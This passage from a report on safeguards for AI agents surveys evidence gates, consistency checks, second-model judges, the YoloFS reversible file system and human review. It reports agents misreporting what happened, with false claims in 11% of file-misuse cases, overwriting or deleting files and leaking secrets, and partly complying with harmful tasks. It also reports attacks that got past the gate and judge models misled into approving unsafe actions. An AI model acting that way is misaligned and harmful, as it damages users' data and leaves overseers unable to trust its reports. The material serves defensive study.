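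Keeping the costs and the threshold in a program outside the model is therefore safer. That program can stop labels that the model is unsure about, but it will pass confident mistakes, such as a 100% "harmless" for `config.yaml`. Confident mistakes can be common. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 answered wrongly while rating its confidence at 9 out of 10 or higher in 6.7% of the legal cases tested, and Meta AI did so in 31.7%.

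### Evidence for the facts behind an action

Another kind of check requires evidence, regardless of the model's confidence. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, studied agents that read screenshots, documents and web pages and then click, type or send emails. They begin with the facts that an action depends on. An email, for example, is safe to send only if the user trusts the recipient and meant to share the attachment. A fact is critical if changing it from true to false would change the correct decision, which can be to allow the action, block it or ask the user. The payee on an invoice is critical because an agent that misreads it may send money to a stranger, whereas misreading the colour of the logo would not change the correct decision.

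An unsupported claim can lead to an action. For example, an agent might look at a payment page and state, without trustworthy evidence, that the page belongs to the supplier. The payment should go ahead only if the statement is true, but the surrounding software has no separate way to check it, so it accepts the agent's word and makes the payment. This can happen even if nobody has hidden an instruction on the page, so a filter that searches for hidden instructions would not prevent it.

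Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of unsupported claims about critical facts that end in an unsafe action. They call this the hallucination-to-action conversion rate.

Their defence adds a gate between the agent's proposal and the tool call:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. A fixed list for that type of action names the three or four facts that need evidence.
3. Separate programs look for each fact in the page's code, in text recognised from the screenshot, and in the structured description of the page that screen readers use. They record what they find, where it came from and how far to trust it.
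4. A program with fixed rules compares these records with the list. It allows the action if the records support every fact. It asks the user if the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and it blocks the action if the evidence contradicts a fact or a required source is missing.

Nothing that the agent writes counts as evidence.

In an audit of 500 tasks, the researchers found 1,103 unsupported claims about critical facts. Without a defence, all of them led to unsafe actions. When the agent was given written safety instructions, 547 did (49.6%). With the gate, none did. The audit used records of planned actions, not live agents. In 200 further tasks, which tested the full evidence-gathering software, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 harmless tasks to finish. In a test with a web browser, it stopped all 85 unsafe actions but referred five of the 35 harmless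 ones to the user.

The gate depends on the programs that supply its evidence. In the first round of attacks on those programs, 15% of 1,500 attempts got past the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did, which suggests a true success rate below about 0.22% for the same kinds of attack, though the result may not hold for new kinds. In a separate test, attackers who could rename or remove the data fields describing a page's content got through in 428 of 600 attempts.

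Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an unsupported claim gets an action approved. The limit adds the risk that the list omits a critical fact, the risk that a bug lets the action bypass the gate, and, for each unsupported fact the action depends on, the risk that a checking program wrongly confirms it. If these risks are 1%, 0.1% and 0.5%, and the action depends on two unsupported facts, the limit is 1% + 0.1% + 2 × 0.5%, or 2.1%.

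The gate adds little running time, since gathering the evidence takes less than 0.2 seconds per task. Writing the lists takes more effort. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to write them for 12 new tools, and its lists contained only 46% of the 50 facts experts had specified, or 88% under looser matching. Further testing and a final expert review, which took less than a minute per tool, raised coverage to 100%.

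A similar gate could catch three of the four mistakes in the project-folder example with simple checks. The mistake about `config.yaml` is harder to catch, because the gate would have to confirm that the file contains no live credential. A program could test the password on the database, but no simple program can determine whether a salary table is suitable for a particular reader or whether a machine's settings are safe to publish. The researchers did not test their gate on such labels. If it relied on a second classifier for them, it would let through that classifier's errors.

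### Withholding actions when predictions disagree

When no program can confirm the facts, a system can look for signs that the model is unsure. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system that does this when it reads security alerts and plans the recovery from a cyberattack. The paper calls an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left to finish the recovery, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Examples are patching a flaw that does not exist and shutting down a machine unrelated to the attack. The definition is broad because it also covers useless actions by a model that read the logs correctly.

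At each stage, the model proposes three actions and predicts how much longer the recovery would take after each one. The system then calculates a consistency score from the spread of the predictions:

consistency = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Here *N* is the number of proposed actions, *Tᵢ* is the prediction for action *i*, and *T̄* is the average prediction. The constant β, which was 0.9 in the experiments, sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. The score is 1 if the model predicts five more steps after each action, and about 0.82 if it predicts five, five and six.

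When the score is above 0.9, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise, it takes no action and collects feedback on the one it would have chosen. The feedback can come from an expert or from a trial on a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of the network. The system then adds the feedback to the model's input and asks for three new proposals.

Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of proposals from which the system would have picked a hallucinated action. They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of such sets should pass. The mathematical guarantee of this limit assumes that new cases are independent and come from the same distribution as those 100, which may not be true of an unfamiliar kind of attack.

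The 5% limit applies to the share of bad sets that pass, and the share of approved actions that are bad can be higher. If half of all sets were bad, and 5% of the bad sets and half of the good ones passed, about 9% of the approved actions would be hallucinated. Each new round of proposals also gives the system another chance to approve a bad one.

On 25 incidents from four public datasets, the system needed an average of 12.02 actions to recover, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three larger models tested. When the researchers removed the step that holds back inconsistent actions, the hallucination rate rose from 2% to 6%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The action count leaves out any time spent waiting for feedback. The system also had an advantage over the larger models because its model had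 extra training on incident response.

This kind of check catches unstable judgements, such as the access decisions that changed between identical requests in Thornton and colleagues' clinic test. It misses errors that the model makes every time. For example, if all three proposals depend on the same misread log line, the predictions may still agree.

### A second model as checker

Models tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). This is one reason to have a separate model check the label.

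In the international testing exercise on leaks and fraud, two judge models and human annotators marked the same runs as pass or fail. Seah and colleagues report that, depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of runs and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. The humans passed only about 35% of all runs, so a program that failed every run would have disagreed with them about as often as the judges did in their worst languages.

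The judges were usually too lenient. In some runs, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for more details. The humans failed these runs because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed them because it had not finished. In another run, a judge noted that the agent had started the task but still classified the result as an "outright refusal".

Some of the disagreement reflects unclear standards. The annotators found some tasks ambiguous, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The judge in the Singapore–Korea evaluation, which answered specific yes-or-no questions, agreed with people much more often. The models and tasks were different, but specific questions probably help, because "Does this email contain an API key?" is easier to answer consistently than "Did the agent behave safely?"

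False evidence that misleads the agent can also mislead a judge. Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as a judge in place of their gate, and it approved 99% of the unsafe actions. The most cautious version reconsidered its answer over several turns, but it still approved 79% of the unsafe actions and allowed only 71% of the harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues had warned the judge in its instructions that pages and emails might be untrustworthy, but it still had to decide from the text which claims to trust.

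*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether it matters which model does the checking. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by a fresh copy and one by a different model found 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, did no better than a fresh copy of Claude.

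Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and concluded that together they were worth only about two independent votes. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, three models estimated their chances of success before starting each programming task. For 87% of tasks, all three agreed on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

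A checker that is 90% accurate overall may catch far fewer than 90% of the agent's mistakes, because the agent's mistakes tend to be on the hard cases. The check is least useful when the agent and the checker lack the same fact, such as whether a password is live, or see only the same part of a file. It also adds little if the checker reads the agent's summary instead of the file. A checker is more likely to catch a slip, such as a password that the agent read but later failed to take into account, or a claim that the record of tool calls contradicts.

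An organisation must also decide what happens when the models disagree. If either model can block publication, the pair will miss fewer secrets but raise more false alarms. Two models that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless files will together flag between 5% and 10% of them. If the second model can overrule the first and release a file, it may undo correct decisions, as the critic and judge did in Larooij and Graus's tests on government records.

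### Reversible changes to files

A system can also make an agent's actions easy to inspect and undo afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) first examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 207 that described actual harm or a working attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the report showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong in 68% of cases and made false claims about what had happened in 11%. Like Cyera's list of incidents, these reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

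The team then built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that sits between the agent and the user's real files. It does three things:

- It holds all the agent's changes in a separate area. The agent sees the files as if the changes had happened, but the originals stay the same until the user accepts them.
- It saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If a "formatting" command has deleted two documents, the agent can return to the previous snapshot.
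- It can ask the user before the agent reads a file. The request names the file, such as a private login key, so the user does not have to work out what a long command will do.

The researchers tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly damaged files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it saw the changes and decided they were normal. In one of these, an installation script had replaced the project's settings, and the agent judged the new ones "safe and expected". The damage was still reversible because the user had not accepted it. The projects were tiny, with at most 41 lines of code, so harmful changes would be harder to spot in a real project.

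On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with the YoloFS file system and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the agent needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 without it. YoloFS slowed ordinary reading and writing by 2% at most.

YoloFS makes wrong edits and deletions visible and reversible, and its list of changes would show that the agent never redacted `meeting_notes.txt`. But it can't undo a disclosure. Zhong and colleagues write that "a leaked credential cannot be unread", and restoring the old version of a file doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded. Replacing the leaked information is possible for a password but not for a patient's medical history.

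Preventing a leak means stopping the agent before it reads or sends the secret. YoloFS can block reading, but only if the user knows which files to protect. The agent may also need to read `config.yaml` to do its job, and YoloFS does not control what the agent later sends over the network, so the decision to publish still needs its own check.

### Human review

People can supply information that no file contains, such as whether a password is live or who may see a salary table. They can also judge cases where the rules are unclear. But they make mistakes, and frequent requests tire them. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both problems.

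The cost rule determines how reliable a reviewer has to be. Suppose one in ten of the files that reach a reviewer contains a secret, and the reviewer wrongly approves 5% of those. Even if the reviewer approves every harmless file, about 0.55% of the approved files will contain a secret, which is above the limit of about 0.2% for a cost ratio of 500 to 1.

Reviewers will probably miss more real problems if most of the agent's warnings are false, which can happen when few files are sensitive. They will also miss problems in material they don't see. A company that reviews only files labelled "sensitive" will not find a password in a file labelled "harmless", and a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may approve a redaction that never happened.

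A reviewer needs to see the text the agent is about to release and the name of the recipient. An organisation can measure how many secrets its reviewers miss by adding files with fake secrets to the review queue and counting how many of those files the reviewers approve.
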